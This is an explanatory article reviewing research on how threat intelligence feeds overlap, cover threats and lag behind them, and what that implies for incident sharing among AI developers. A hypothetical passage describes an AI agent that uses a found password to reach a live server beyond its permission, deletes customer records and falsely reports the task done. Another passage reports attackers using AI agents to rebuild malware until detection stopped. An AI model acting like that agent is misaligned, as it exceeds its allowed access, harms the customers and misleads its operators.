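# What measured failures of cyber threat intelligence sharing predict for AI incident exchange

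## What is shared and how sharing is measured

Cyber threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that others can use to defend themselves. Companies, governments and volunteer groups exchange it because attackers tend to reuse their tools, so what one target learns can help the next. Companies that build large AI models have begun to exchange similar information about people who use their models for fraud, espionage and hacking, and about cases where the models themselves misbehave.

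Cybersecurity exchanges are much older than AI incident exchanges, and researchers have measured how well they work. The results are mostly disappointing. Whether AI exchanges are likely to have the same problems depends on what caused them. Judging the causes requires knowing what the cybersecurity exchanges share and what the measurements mean.

### From an attack on one firm to a block at another

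Much of the information shared consists of indicators. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, defines these as technical traces which suggest that an attack is imminent, is under way or may already have succeeded. Indicators are machine-readable and include IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), domain names, web addresses and file hashes. A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash and any change to a file gives a different one.

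Suppose an employee of firm A opens a fake invoice attached to an email. The attachment installs a program, which contacts a server at the address 203.0.113.7 and waits for commands. Firm A's security team notices the odd traffic, takes the laptop off the network and extracts two indicators, the program's hash and the server's address. After checking that no legitimate service uses the address, the team sends both indicators to a group of firms it trusts, with a note on when it saw them and each one's role in the attack. Firm B, a member of the group, loads them into its mail filter and firewall.

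A week later the fake invoice arrives at firm B. If the attacker hasn't changed the program, the mail filter matches its hash and discards the message. If the attacker has recompiled it, the hash no longer matches and someone may well open the attachment, but the firewall still blocks the connection to 203.0.113.7, so the program receives no instructions. Johnson and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from the security specialist Tony Sager, say that sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention".

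The attacker eventually abandons the server, and the hosting company rents the address to a florist, whom Firm B is now blocking. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), a document from the body that standardises internet protocols, therefore describes a life cycle that ends in removal: defenders discover an indicator, assess it, share it, deploy it, react when it turns up, and finally remove it. It also describes a trade-off, seen in the invoice example, between how precise an indicator is and how hard it is for the attacker to change. A hash identifies one exact file, so it almost never flags an innocent one, but an attacker can change it easily. An IP address is harder to change but identifies the attacker less precisely, because cloud customers may share an address or pass it on.

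Firm A's note matters as much as the two indicators because it supplies context: why the item is bad, how someone saw it, and whether it is still current. Firm B needs this context to decide whether to block the address, watch it or only log it. Defenders sometimes remove the context because they fear revealing too much about their own breach. In the experience of Paine et al., this self-censorship is worse in larger groups, in groups with a wider range of expertise, and in groups whose members don't much trust each other. If they are right, an exchange that recruits more members may get less context from each of them.

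### Open, shared and paid sources

Indicators are usually distributed in feeds, which are regularly updated lists from one source. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the sources into open, shared and paid. Open sources are mostly public blocklists that anyone can download. Shared sources are communities whose members give each other their own findings without payment. Paid sources are commercial vendors, who add their own research and whatever their products observe on customers' networks. They vet their customers so that attackers can't easily check whether anyone has spotted them. Defenders use a mix of all three types, and a survey cited in the paper found that organisations used an average of 7.7 sources.

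The best-known form of shared source is the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a typically nonprofit organisation through which operators in one sector of critical infrastructure exchange warnings. According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, the idea goes back to a US presidential directive of May 1998, after which the government asked each sector to set up its own organisation. The council coordinates the centres and now comprises 28 organisations. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight — What Is an ISAC?*, an ISAC collects information from its members, analyses it and sends the results back out with advice, and is outside the federal government by design.

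That arrangement depends on contributors, the members who supply information as well as receive it. Johnson and colleagues note that many organisations only receive information.

The kinds of source overlap. Some ISACs sell feeds, and some commercial services mainly repackage other people's lists. One such service studied in *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) drew on more than a hundred public and private sources. Aggregation on this scale can erase the record of who first saw an indicator and how, so ten feeds that list the same address may reflect ten separate sightings or one sighting copied nine times.

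### Volume, overlap, exclusive share and latency

Li and colleagues also defined a set of exact measures, which later studies reuse in whole or in part. The simplest is volume, the number of distinct indicators that appear in a feed over the study period, written |A| for a feed A. Volume is easy to count, but it can overstate a feed's value, since a thousand addresses used to probe the whole internet for decades-old flaws may be less useful to you than one address used to target your industry.

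Overlap is the share of one feed's indicators that also appear in another. Take two invented feeds which both set out to list machines that scan the internet for weak spots. Feed A contains 5 addresses, feed B contains 50, and 4 addresses appear in both. Writing A ∩ B for the entries they have in common:

overlap of A with B = |A ∩ B| / |A| = 4/5 = 80%

overlap of B with A = |A ∩ B| / |B| = 4/50 = 8%

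The four shared addresses make up 80% of feed A but only 8% of feed B, so a statement that two feeds "overlap by 80%" means very little unless the denominator is given. A buyer who already has B gains one address by adding A, while a buyer who has A gains 46 by adding B. Li and colleagues call this gain, as a fraction of the added feed, its differential contribution, which equals 1 minus the overlap. Real feeds can differ in size far more than this invented pair. In one case, 93% of the 10,142 addresses in a list of password-guessing machines also appeared in a list of 542,167, but the shared addresses made up less than 2% of the larger list.

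Exclusive share is the fraction of a feed's indicators that appear in no other feed compared:

exclusive share of A = |A \ (all other feeds)| / |A|

where the backslash means "with these removed". If A and B are the only feeds in the study, A has an exclusive share of 1/5, or 20%, and B has 46/50, or 92%. Now add a feed C that happens to contain A's one remaining address. A's exclusive share drops to zero although nothing about A has changed. The figure belongs to the set of feeds compared as much as to the feed.

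Measured overlap also depends on how long an entry counts. Some feeds publish a current list and delete old entries; others only report new sightings and leave the expiry date to the user. Li and colleagues treated the entries in such feeds as valid for 30 days. Bouwman and colleagues allowed 360 days to give their feeds every chance to match. A longer window can only add matches, so window length matters when comparing overlap figures from different studies.

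Overlap also puts an upper limit on coverage, the share of all real threats of a given kind that a feed contains. If every entry in A and B is genuine, at least 51 scanning machines exist, and A, which lists 5 of them, covers less than 10%. Two accurate feeds that aim at the same threats and have almost nothing in common can't both be nearly complete. If each contained 80% of those threats, they would have to share at least 60% of them, which is an overlap of at least 75% (60 out of 80).

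The inference holds only if the feeds are meant to cover the same threats, so Li and colleagues sorted their address feeds into six kinds of threat before calculating exclusive shares. High overlap does not support the opposite inference, because both feeds may cover the same small part of the internet, or one may copy the other.

Latency is the delay between a threat's first appearance and its appearance in a given feed. In practice "first appearance" usually has to mean the first appearance in any of the feeds compared:

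latency of item x in A = (time x enters A) − (time x first enters any feed)

If an address enters feed A at noon on Monday and feed B at noon on Wednesday, its latency is zero in A and 48 hours in B. A feed's overall latency is the median across the items it shares with other feeds. This measure has two weaknesses. Only items that appear in at least two feeds have a meaningful latency, so when feeds have few items in common, the median rests on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. And a latency of zero means only that the feed listed the item first among those compared; the attack may already have been running for months.

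### Coverage and accuracy need a reference

All the measures so far come from comparing lists with lists. Coverage and accuracy compare a list with the world. Let T be the set of everything that a feed is supposed to contain:

coverage of A = |A ∩ T| / |T|

accuracy of A = |A ∩ T| / |A|

A feed has low coverage when it misses threats and low accuracy when it contains false positives. A false positive is a harmless item listed as a threat, or an item that nobody can act on without harming legitimate users. For example, malware uses Google's public name server, which translates domain names into addresses, but so do many legitimate users.

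Nobody has T, because attackers hide and no single organisation sees more than a fraction of their activity. Li and colleagues knew of no method for establishing the truth at any reasonable scale, so researchers build partial substitutes.

For accuracy, the substitute is a list H of items that certainly don't belong. Theirs had three ingredients: addresses that had been unreachable on the internet for the whole week before they entered a feed, addresses behind websites that stayed among the 25,000 most popular throughout the study, and addresses of five large content delivery networks, whose shared machines serve hundreds of thousands of sites. This gives a bound:

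accuracy of A ≤ |A \ H| / |A|

If one of feed A's five addresses belongs to a content delivery network, A's accuracy is at most 80%. It could be much lower, since the other four may be wrong in ways that H can't reveal. Using H also takes some judgement, because certain spam feeds list unreachable addresses on purpose.

Estimating coverage requires a large set R of items that do belong in a feed. Li and colleagues used a network telescope, which records traffic sent to a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Ordinary users have little reason to contact an unused address, so a machine that tries many of them is probably scanning. They counted a machine as a scanner if it contacted 25 different addresses on the same port within five minutes. If the telescope records 200 scanners and feed B lists 40 of them, B's estimated coverage is |B ∩ R| / |R|, or 20%. For malicious files,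 they used VirusTotal, a service that checks each uploaded file with more than 70 antivirus engines, and counted how many of a feed's hashes had been flagged by at least one engine. Both references also help measure latency, since they record when a scanner or file was first noticed outside the feeds.

These stand-ins for ground truth are best for crude, widespread attacks and worst for the targeted ones that expensive vendors promise to catch. A network telescope records machines that scan indiscriminately but misses those that probe only a few chosen victims. Antivirus scanners may not recognise malware built for a single company.

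Nobody has solved this problem, but researchers still use the measures. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) assessed the volume, timeliness, coverage and quality of threat data in STIX, the common format for describing cyber threats. Marra and Polito (2026) compared sources by exclusivity, overlap and timeliness.

### Misuse intelligence and failure reports

In AI, the term "incident information" covers two different things. Misuse intelligence is information about people or groups who use AI models for harm, including their accounts and methods. A failure report describes an AI system itself acting in an unintended or harmful way.

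Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a good example of misuse intelligence. The company, which develops the Claude models, describes an espionage group that it labels GTG-20006 and links to Russia. The group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the detection stopped. Anthropic disrupted the activity and, where it judged this appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners. Its *Threat Intelligence* page describes the routine behind such cases, which any security team would recognize. The company detects suspicious activity, investigates it, attributes it if the evidence allows, and bans the accounts.

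File hashes were always fragile indicators, but changing them used to take an attacker some work. GTG-20006 had automated that work, so a partner who received only the hashes would have had something close to a list of files the group no longer used. The description of the method would stay useful for longer.

A failure report might describe a company that tells an AI agent to clear old files from a test server. The agent finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to log in to the live server, deletes customer records there and says the job is done. This failure involves no attacker and no address to block. Another company that runs the same model would want to know the model version, the instructions, the agent's permissions and how anyone noticed the problem. If a backup system had stopped the deletion, the event would have been a near miss, meaning that there was a real risk of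 an incident but none occurred.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, distinguishes two channels. Information sharing is continuous, mostly voluntary and runs in several directions, while incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, triggered by a defined event. Under the brief's approach, near misses would go mainly through the voluntary channel. Both channels can carry failure reports and misuse intelligence, so knowing the channel isn't enough to tell which kind of information was shared.

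### When a finding carries over

Cybersecurity resembles AI, but less closely for failure reports than for misuse intelligence. A sharing failure measured in cybersecurity predicts one in AI only if its cause is also present in AI.

The florist shows how the rule works. Address lists go stale partly because hosting companies give old addresses to new customers. An AI developer that bans an account doesn't normally give the account to somebody else, so this cause gives no reason to expect that lists of banned accounts will start to flag innocent people. Reluctance to contribute, however, seems to have the same cause in both fields, so we can still expect it in AI sharing. Johnson and colleagues describe lawyers and executives who restrict what a firm may disclose about attacks, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that AI sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, liability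 or a loss of competitive advantage.

If the cause of a failure in threat intelligence sharing is absent from AI incident exchange, there is one less reason to expect that failure, but the exchange may still fail for other reasons. Causes are also harder to establish than failures. Anyone with two feeds can count the entries they share, but the explanation for a low count is often a hypothesis that fits the data. A prediction about AI can be no more certain than the explanation it relies on.

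## Forty-seven threat feeds compared

Li and colleagues applied their measures to feeds they downloaded hourly from December 2017 to July 2018. After removing duplicates, they had 47 lists of IP addresses and 8 lists of file hashes. Some were public blocklists. Others came from a paid service that rates addresses, a paid aggregator, and Facebook ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of companies shared threat data.

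The 47 feeds came from fewer than 47 organisations because Li and colleagues split a source into several feeds if it covered several kinds of threat. The paid rating service accounts for five of them, and Badips, which collects attack reports from its users, accounts for ten.

### Most indicators appear in one feed only

The address feeds fall into six groups. "Botnets" here are infected machines that an attacker controls remotely, and "malware servers" are machines that distribute malicious programs or send them commands.

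| Kind of threat | Feeds | Addresses in smallest and largest feed | Median exclusive share | Share of all addresses that appear in one feed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 9 | 1,572 to 425,967 | 62.0% | 73% |
| Password guessing | 9 | 10,142 to 542,167 | 62.7% | 88% |
| Malware servers | 11 | 185 to 234,470 | 61.0% | over 97% |
| Botnets | 8 | 2,600 to 180,034 | 90.9% | over 97% |
| Remote exploits | 5 | 737 to 305,020 | 97.5% | over 97% |
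| Spam | 5 | 11,292 to 543,583 | 90.5% | over 97% |

The last column pools all the feeds in a group and counts each address once, so big feeds dominate it. That explains the odd-looking row for malware servers. Nine of those eleven feeds hold only about 6,000 addresses between them, and several share a good part of their entries with the largest feed. The other two hold about 265,000 addresses and share almost none.

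Most small feeds include threats that the large ones miss. Malc0de, a malware list, had only 865 addresses, but 61% of them were unique to it, even though the largest feed in its group was about 270 times its size.

The hash feeds had even less in common. Facebook's contained 944,257 hashes, about 24 times as many as the next largest, and more than 99.99% of them appeared in no other feed. The lowest such share among the eight feeds was 72%. Some of this is unsurprising, because hashes are easy to change and a few of the feeds covered only one malware family. But several were general lists, and those hardly overlapped either.

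Li and colleagues had also collected 43 of the address feeds from January to August 2016. Many had changed greatly by 2018. One scanning feed was adding more than 14 times as many addresses a day, and a botnet feed had shrunk by 95%. But the overlap between feeds had barely changed. In 2016, too, more than 90% of the indicators appeared in only one feed, and the few pairs of feeds that shared many indicators were largely the same.

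Earlier researchers had found much the same. Metcalf and Spring, in *Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis*, followed 18 lists of domain names and 67 lists of IP addresses from March 2013 to June 2014. Of 30.8 million domains, 96.2% were on only one list, as were 82.5% of 121.9 million addresses. They thought the figure for addresses was too low because internet providers reassign addresses, so two lists can contain the same address for two unrelated machines. When they counted an address as a duplicate only if one list consistently added addresses before the other, the share of unduplicated addresses rose to 95.2%. They expected the true share to be between 82.5% and 95.2%.

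*Taster's choice* (Pitsillidis, Kanich and colleagues, 2012) compared feeds of domains advertised in spam. According to Li and colleagues, it showed that the feeds give different pictures of spam and suit different questions. Google researchers later found little in common even among abuse data from six of the company's own services.

No one seems to have repeated the 2018 study exactly, but newer comparisons agree with it. *Blocklist Babel* (2021) covered 2,093 free blocklists and more than 13.5 million records, and found generally low overlap. *RBL Evaluation Methodology* (Lloyd, Hernández-Gañán and Tajalizadehkhoob, 2023) compared domain blocklists for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, and found that most overlaps were below about 5%. The exceptions came from large lists that absorb open ones. SURBL, for instance, contained 85% of the phishing list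 OpenPhish, which contained 1.5% of SURBL. *TIBlender* (2026) compared the indicators its system extracted from social media posts with six public feeds. Each feed lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of those indicators.

### Complementary lists or small samples

The low overlap is real and has persisted for more than a decade, but its meaning is less clear. Feeds may complement each other because each follows a different kind of threat, or they may all follow much the same threats and each catch only a few.

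Metcalf and Spring think the lists complement each other. Each list, they argue, reflects a type of malicious behaviour, a detection method and a vantage point on the network, and list makers spread out across these combinations like species avoiding competition. They also tested whether lists that look unrelated could be tracking the same servers. One server can host 10,000 malicious domains, and two lists that each contain a different half of them would have no domains in common. To catch such cases, they looked up every domain hosted at each listed address. Of the 212 million domains this produced for 2012, 77% still belonged to only one of 11 lists. They advised defenders to obtain and evaluate as many lists as practical.

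If the lists are small samples instead, collecting more of them still helps, but all of them together will miss most threats. The same applies to an exchange among AI developers. Pooling what they know could give a fairly full picture if each developer encounters different attackers. But if each notices only a few attackers from a large population they all face, the pooled list will still miss most of them, though it will be better than any single developer's list.

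How people interpret low overlap also affects how they measure crime. *How Choice of Reputation Blocklists Affects DNS Abuse Metrics* (Hernandez Ganan, July 2025) ranked domain endings, such as .com, by how much abuse blocklists recorded under each. One ending ranked eighth when all the lists were used and 51st when only the open ones were.

A 2026 dispute concerned the same issue. The consultancy Interisle found that 10% of the domains registered in 2025 under generic endings were already on security feeds and blocklists as malicious. *What the Interisle Report Reveals and What It Does Not*, a CircleID article from a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that a listing may justify a quick, reversible block but isn't enough evidence to suspend a domain. Aaron replied for Interisle in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that lists overlap little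 because each has limited visibility, so counts based on them are more likely too low than too high. Both sides had a stake in the answer because Interisle was defending its own report and the association's members include companies that would have to suspend the domains.

### What the telescope recorded

Lists can overlap little because they complement each other or because each is a small sample, so comparing them with each other can't settle which is true. But for scanning, Li and colleagues had an outside reference, the network telescope run by the University of California, San Diego.

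From January to March 2018, 20,674,149 addresses sent enough traffic to the telescope to count as scanners. The threshold was 25 probes in five minutes. Because the telescope occupied about 1/256 of the IPv4 address space, a machine that picks its targets at random would have to send about 6,400 probes in five minutes to meet that threshold, so these scanners were fairly conspicuous.

Over the same three months the nine scanning feeds together listed 425,286 addresses, of which the telescope had recorded 363,799 as scanners. That gives two fractions:

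share of the feeds' addresses that the telescope confirms = 363,799 / 425,286 ≈ 85.5%

share of the telescope's scanners that the feeds contain = 363,799 / 20,674,149 ≈ 1.8%

The feeds did somewhat better on aggressive scanners. Li and colleagues measured a scanner's size by how many of the telescope's addresses it contacted in a day. Together, the feeds contained around 10% of the scanners that contacted more than 10,000 addresses. Coverage was higher still for larger scanners, and large feeds covered more than small ones.

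The 85.5% is better evidence of why the feeds overlap so little than the more famous 1.8%. The telescope would not have recorded so many of the feeds' unshared addresses scanning if those addresses were mostly mistakes, or if each feed followed a special kind of scanner that only its own sensors could detect. So for scanning, the small-sample explanation fits better. Most of what these feeds list comes from one large population, and each feed holds a small part of it.

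At least one feed, PA Snort BlockList, was an exception. The telescope confirmed only 8% of its addresses, and the feed had almost no overlap with the others. It may have been tracking something different, or it may often have been wrong, and the test doesn't show which.

The scanning feeds aren't random samples, either. Two random samples that each contain less than 2% of a population should share less than 2% of their entries, but the overlap was above 10% in 29 of the 72 comparisons between scanning feeds. Presumably the noisiest scanners appear on several lists while most of the others appear on none, which would also explain why coverage rises with scanner size.

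*The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) reports a similar pattern for attacks that flood a target with traffic. The targets known to Netscout, a security company, overlapped by only 2% to 6% with those of each of four academic observatories. Netscout knew of 20% of the few targets that all four observatories recorded. The comparison used only about 28% of Netscout's alerts, so the true overlap may be higher.

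The telescope is an imperfect baseline. Almost four years before Li and colleagues published the test, Metcalf and Spring argued that any baseline is itself another blocklist, with its own method and its own position on the network. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) notes that some scanning is localised, so no single telescope records all of it. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) checks telescopes against blocklists instead, using the lists to validate the thresholds by which telescopes identify scanners, and warns that such lists favour addresses noisy enough for someone to report. If the telescope also misses quiet and local scanners, there are more than 20.7 million scanners in total, and the feeds' real coverage is probably even lower than measured.

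Reassigned addresses have the opposite effect, making the feeds' coverage look lower than it was. An infected home router that gets a new address every day could count as 90 scanners in three months, and a feed that listed it once would seem to have missed the other 89. But even if the telescope's total were ten times the actual number of machines, the feeds would have covered at most about 18% of those machines.

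Low coverage of scanners may also matter less than it seems if most of the missing ones only probe for old flaws. The 2% applies only to scanning. Nobody had a comparable reference for botnets, exploits or malware servers, where the overlaps were lowest, so both explanations remain possible there.

Other references give much higher coverage for other threats. Li and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which spam blocklists caught 65% of the addresses that sent mail to two spam traps. *BotScan* (Alam, Jain and colleagues, 2026) searched the internet for live servers that control botnets of hacked household devices and found 896. Three widely used feeds had covered 87.5% of them, missing 112. That figure probably overstates the feeds' coverage, because the search used records of known servers to decide where to look and so was more likely to find servers in places that somebody had already reported.

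Coverage also depends on what one counts. In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) counted attacks instead of addresses. For 54 confirmed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, they checked whether a public source had ever published anything that matched the software flaw, malware, attacker or infrastructure involved. Just two types of source covered 50 of the 54. One match is enough to cover an attack that may have involved hundreds of addresses, so coverage of attacks can be high even when coverage of indicators is very low. The study also included an attack only if some public source had given a relevant signal by the day it happened, which helped raise the figure.

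Li and colleagues suggest that feeds catch so little because there are so many malicious addresses and files, each collection method tends to find different ones, and attackers don't target everyone equally. Later work suggests another cause is that vendors keep findings to themselves.

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and sent a different one to each of 30 security vendors. When run, each program contacted its own unique web domain, so the researchers could tell when a vendor had passed on the file or the domain. Someone analysed 20 of the 30 programs, almost always starting within half an hour, but only 17% of the vendors shared what they had extracted. The rate for real malware may be higher, because a vendor that recognised its program as harmless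 had good reason not to pass it on. But vendors not sharing is the explanation for low coverage that has the least to do with IP addresses and file hashes, and it could apply to any group of companies that hold useful information about attackers.

### Days behind, and occasionally years

The scanning feeds were all fairly quick compared with each other. Eight of the nine had enough addresses in common with other feeds to compare, and seven of those eight were first to list at least a quarter of their shared addresses. A small Facebook feed kept up with feeds that added more than ten times as many addresses a day, so larger feeds weren't necessarily faster.

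Timing also gives weak evidence about copying. The largest password-guessing list contains nearly all of the smallest one, and 88% of the addresses they share appeared on the largest list first, so it can't have copied most of them from the smallest. We can't tell from the timing whether the smallest list copied from the largest or both recorded the same attackers.

The scanning feeds looked slower when compared with the telescope. Their median delay was one to three days, except for one feed with a median of almost nine. But every scanning feed had listed more than 2% of its addresses before the telescope recorded them, and two feeds, including Facebook's, had listed more than 10% first.

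For file hashes, Li and colleagues measured the delay from the day someone first uploaded the file to VirusTotal to the day a feed listed its hash. Three feeds had a median delay of zero days, but a feed called PA OSINT listed a quarter of its hashes at least 1,680 days late, or more than four and a half years. A late entry can help someone investigate a past break-in, because an old malicious file is still malicious, but it doesn't warn anyone about a new attack.

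Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tracked indicators for six serious software flaws across 16 providers, which they describe as having minimal overlap. The first indicators appeared between 2 and 30 days after the official notice of the flaw. The slowest case was MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Emeksiz and colleagues date the start of mass attacks on it to May 27, 2023, so the first addresses tied to the flaw reached these feeds more than five weeks after the attacks began. After the first batch, the published share of the eventual 149 addresses rose from 44% to 98% in five days.

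In the experiment by Galloway and colleagues, vendors usually extracted an indicator from a malicious file within seconds, but some then took hours or days to share it. Faster analysis would do little to shorten that delay.

### Entries that don't belong

Li and colleagues looked for false positives by checking the address feeds against their list of addresses that nobody should block. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one unreachable address, and in 13 of them more than 1% of the new entries were unreachable. An unreachable address is suspicious in a list of password guessers, because a machine has to be reachable to attempt a login.

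The paid service's spam feed had the worst figure, 78.7%. It probably lists unreachable addresses on purpose because criminals control them. Its rate was 59.3% in 2016, so a deliberate policy seems more likely than a temporary fault.

Twelve feeds also included addresses that internet standards reserve for private networks, testing and similar purposes. These addresses should never appear on the public internet, and a simple automatic check would have removed them. The paid service's feeds contained more than a hundred of them.

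Twenty-one feeds listed addresses behind very popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. Most feeds had no addresses from the big content delivery networks, but a few had many. These addresses made up 1,040 of the 10,414 new entries (10%) in AlienVault's public list. Attackers do abuse these networks, so some of the entries may describe real attacks, but a firewall can't safely block those addresses. Neither a feed's size nor its speed reliably predicted whether it had these problems.

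Facebook's list of malicious files was the hardest feed to judge. Li and colleagues looked up a random sample of 80,000 of its hashes in VirusTotal. In their results table, at least one antivirus engine flagged 12.09% of them. Another 50.50% were in VirusTotal but no engine flagged them, and the remaining 37.41% were not in VirusTotal. (The paper's text gives the detection rate as 37%, which looks like a mix-up with that last figure.) The next largest hash feed had a detection rate of 99.94%.

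So either most of Facebook's list was wrong, or it contained malware that antivirus companies didn't know about. Li and colleagues lean towards the second, because Facebook faces threats made specially for it, such as malicious browser extensions. They also compared the list with databases of ordinary software and found about a thousand matches, roughly 0.1% of the feed. That rules out a list full of common programs, but it doesn't show that the other files were malicious. VirusTotal can't show that either if the files' makers targeted only Facebook. Li and colleagues couldn't access the most expensive feeds, which are supposed to be best at catching such targeted threats.

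## Two expensive vendors tracking the same attackers

The paid services that Li and colleagues examined cost $1,000 to $10,000 a year and mostly curated lists from elsewhere. Vendors at the top of the market do their own research and charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000. Their licences forbid customers to pass the data on, even to researchers. Bouwman and colleagues gained access when one of them became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two of the market leaders.

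The intern analysed the data on the organisation's premises and gave the rest of the team only aggregate results. In return for access, the team agreed not to identify the organisation or the vendors, so outsiders can't check the figures against the original data. The data consisted of 7,308 reports from 2013 to 2018 and 420,173 accompanying indicators. The reports describe malware, attackers' methods or current events, and the indicators are IP addresses, domains and file hashes. Each vendor divided its output into five to ten topics, such as espionage or the financial industry. The organisation had bought three to five topics from each vendor, covering the same subjects.

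### One group of attackers, many names

A fair test of two vendors compares what they know about the same attackers, but vendors make up their own names for attacker groups. The group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard may be Cozy Bear, APT29 or UNC2452 to another company, according to Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming*.

Bouwman and colleagues translated the vendors' names for attacker groups using a public table maintained by Florian Roth, a security researcher. The vendors had named a group for 60% of their indicators. Using the table, the team could match about 30% of all indicators to a common group. Both vendors tracked 22 of these groups.

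If the table wrongly treats two names as the same attacker, the overlap will look too low, because the comparison is then between different attackers. Bouwman and colleagues expected that other specialists would have corrected any mistakes. The security company CrowdStrike trusts such tables less. In June 2025 it announced a joint table with Microsoft, for which the two companies' own analysts matched more than 80 groups. CrowdStrike (2025) argues that most earlier attempts came from outsiders, who had to judge from public material whether two companies were describing the same attackers. That seems true of Roth's table.

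Even the companies' own analysts may not be able to match each other's groups exactly. Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) merges two naming systems the company had run side by side, and renames APT29 ICE RELIC. It also warns that different companies' groups can rarely be compared directly, because no two organisations see the same activity. AI developers have this problem too. GTG-20006 is Anthropic's own label, and another developer with the same people among its users would need details of their accounts or methods to recognise them.

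### Few matches, and late ones

The two vendors had very little in common, whether or not the comparison relied on group names.

| Comparison | Period | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1's indicators that vendor 2 also listed | August to December 2018 | 13.0% |
| Vendor 2's indicators that vendor 1 also listed | August to December 2018 | 1.3% |
| IP addresses tied to the 22 groups | 2013 to 2018 | 2.8% on average |
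| Domains tied to the 22 groups | 2013 to 2018 | 4.0% on average |
| File hashes tied to the 22 groups | 2013 to 2018 | 2.5% on average |

The overlap for the 22 groups both vendors claimed to track is lower than 13%, but the two figures have different denominators. The 13% is a share of vendor 1's list alone, while the paper's charts for the 22 groups appear to split the combined lists into indicators from vendor 1 only, vendor 2 only, and both. Overall, the vendors had 44 indicators in common in those five months of 2018, which implies lists of about 340 and 3,400 indicators. That overlap is only about 1.2% of the two lists combined, so the vendors probably agreed somewhat more about the groups they both claimed to track, but still very little.

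Dividing by the combined list also produces low figures whenever one list is much longer than the other. If vendor 2's list contained all of vendor 1's indicators and was ten times as long, the overlap would be only 10%. Overlap also varied a lot between groups, which the averages don't show. Most of it came from a handful of groups, and the highest figure for any group was 21.0%, for IP addresses.

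Bouwman and colleagues call their figures upper bounds because their 360-day window made matches more likely. An address that vendor 1 listed in January and vendor 2 listed in November could still count as a match.

The overlap between everything the vendors knew could be higher than these figures, because the team couldn't see any matching indicators that vendor 2 published under topics the organisation hadn't bought. The team also left out a bulk feed that one vendor sold without reports, because the other vendor had nothing comparable.

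When both vendors listed an indicator, the slower one was on average more than a month behind. Vendor 1 was first 16 times, by an average of 45 days, and vendor 2 was first 28 times. They almost never listed the same indicator within a week of each other. The sample is only 44 indicators, and its dates are unclear. A chart caption gives the period as 2013 to 2018, but 44 is also the number of indicators that both vendors listed during a five-month window in late 2018. If these are the same indicators, the true average delay may be longer, because that window would miss any delay of more than five months.

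The vendors had even less in common with open sources. Bouwman and colleagues compared them with four free lists: AlienVault, Blocklist.de, CINSscore and Emerging Threats. They again tried to maximize overlap. Other open lists often reuse three of these lists, and the fourth let its users extract indicators from published reports, which might include the vendors' own. The team also compared five months of the vendors' data with one month of the open lists. Of 187,996 open indicators, vendor 1 had 3 and vendor 2 had 10.

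The matching method seems to have worked, because it found plenty of overlap among the open lists. For example, CINSscore contained 78% of AlienVault's addresses. The team removed every address that was already on an open list on the first day because they couldn't tell when it had been added, and this reduced the number of matches. The open lists consisted of IP addresses, so the comparison doesn't cover domains or hashes.

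The vendors were first with only 5 of the 13 shared indicators, a sample too small to show who is faster. But one interviewee, who led an intelligence team at an oil and gas company, often heard about threats sooner from a network of firms in the same sector than from paid vendors.

### Analysts' time is scarcer than data

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals whose organisations bought threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and 3 in Japan. They asked open questions about how the buyers used each source and what they valued in it, without suggesting any criteria.

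All 14 said they valued context. Eleven wanted data clean enough to load into automated systems without causing many false alarms. Half mentioned coverage, but they meant coverage of threats to their own organisation, and none seemed to be asking whether a feed listed all of an attacker's servers. Only three mentioned price.

The price of a feed matters less than the cost of staff, which is higher. A team leader at a bank said an intelligence team of six or seven people, with their tools, cost €1 million to €1.5 million a year. A feed cost €115,000 to €135,000. One vendor might send a customer about 100 reports and 2,500 indicators a month, or roughly five reports every working day.

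The buyers judged sources largely by how they affected analysts' work. The head of a security team at an internet provider said one commercial source had "a negative value" because staff had to investigate its alarms, most of which were false. An analyst at a bank tended to ignore emails from a trusted sharing community because there were so many, while the bank's analysts usually looked into reports from another source that wrote only twice a year. Both of these sources may well have been accurate. Members of an AI exchange could likewise ignore accurate reports if they receive more than their staff can read.

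Buyers mostly chose their sources informally. Six of the 14 had defined some criteria or intelligence requirements, and a research manager described the method as "just a feeling of the analysts". One bank tested four vendors. When an advanced attacker turned up, it asked them separately what they knew and compared their answers with its own observations. One vendor had nothing, one was completely wrong, and two were right. The bank repeated the exercise a few times before it settled on those two.

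Fourteen people recruited through personal networks and LinkedIn can't represent all buyers, but *Looking under the Streetlights* (Egbers, 2021) found a similar pattern with a different method. Egbers, a co-author of the earlier paper, studied five expensive vendors at an organisation whose staff could rate each report from one to five stars. No vendor had more than 7% of its indicators in common with the others. The 623 ratings had no consistent relationship with the usual measures, such as how many indicators a report contained or how early it published them. The few correlations that appeared changed when Egbers shifted the measurement period slightly.

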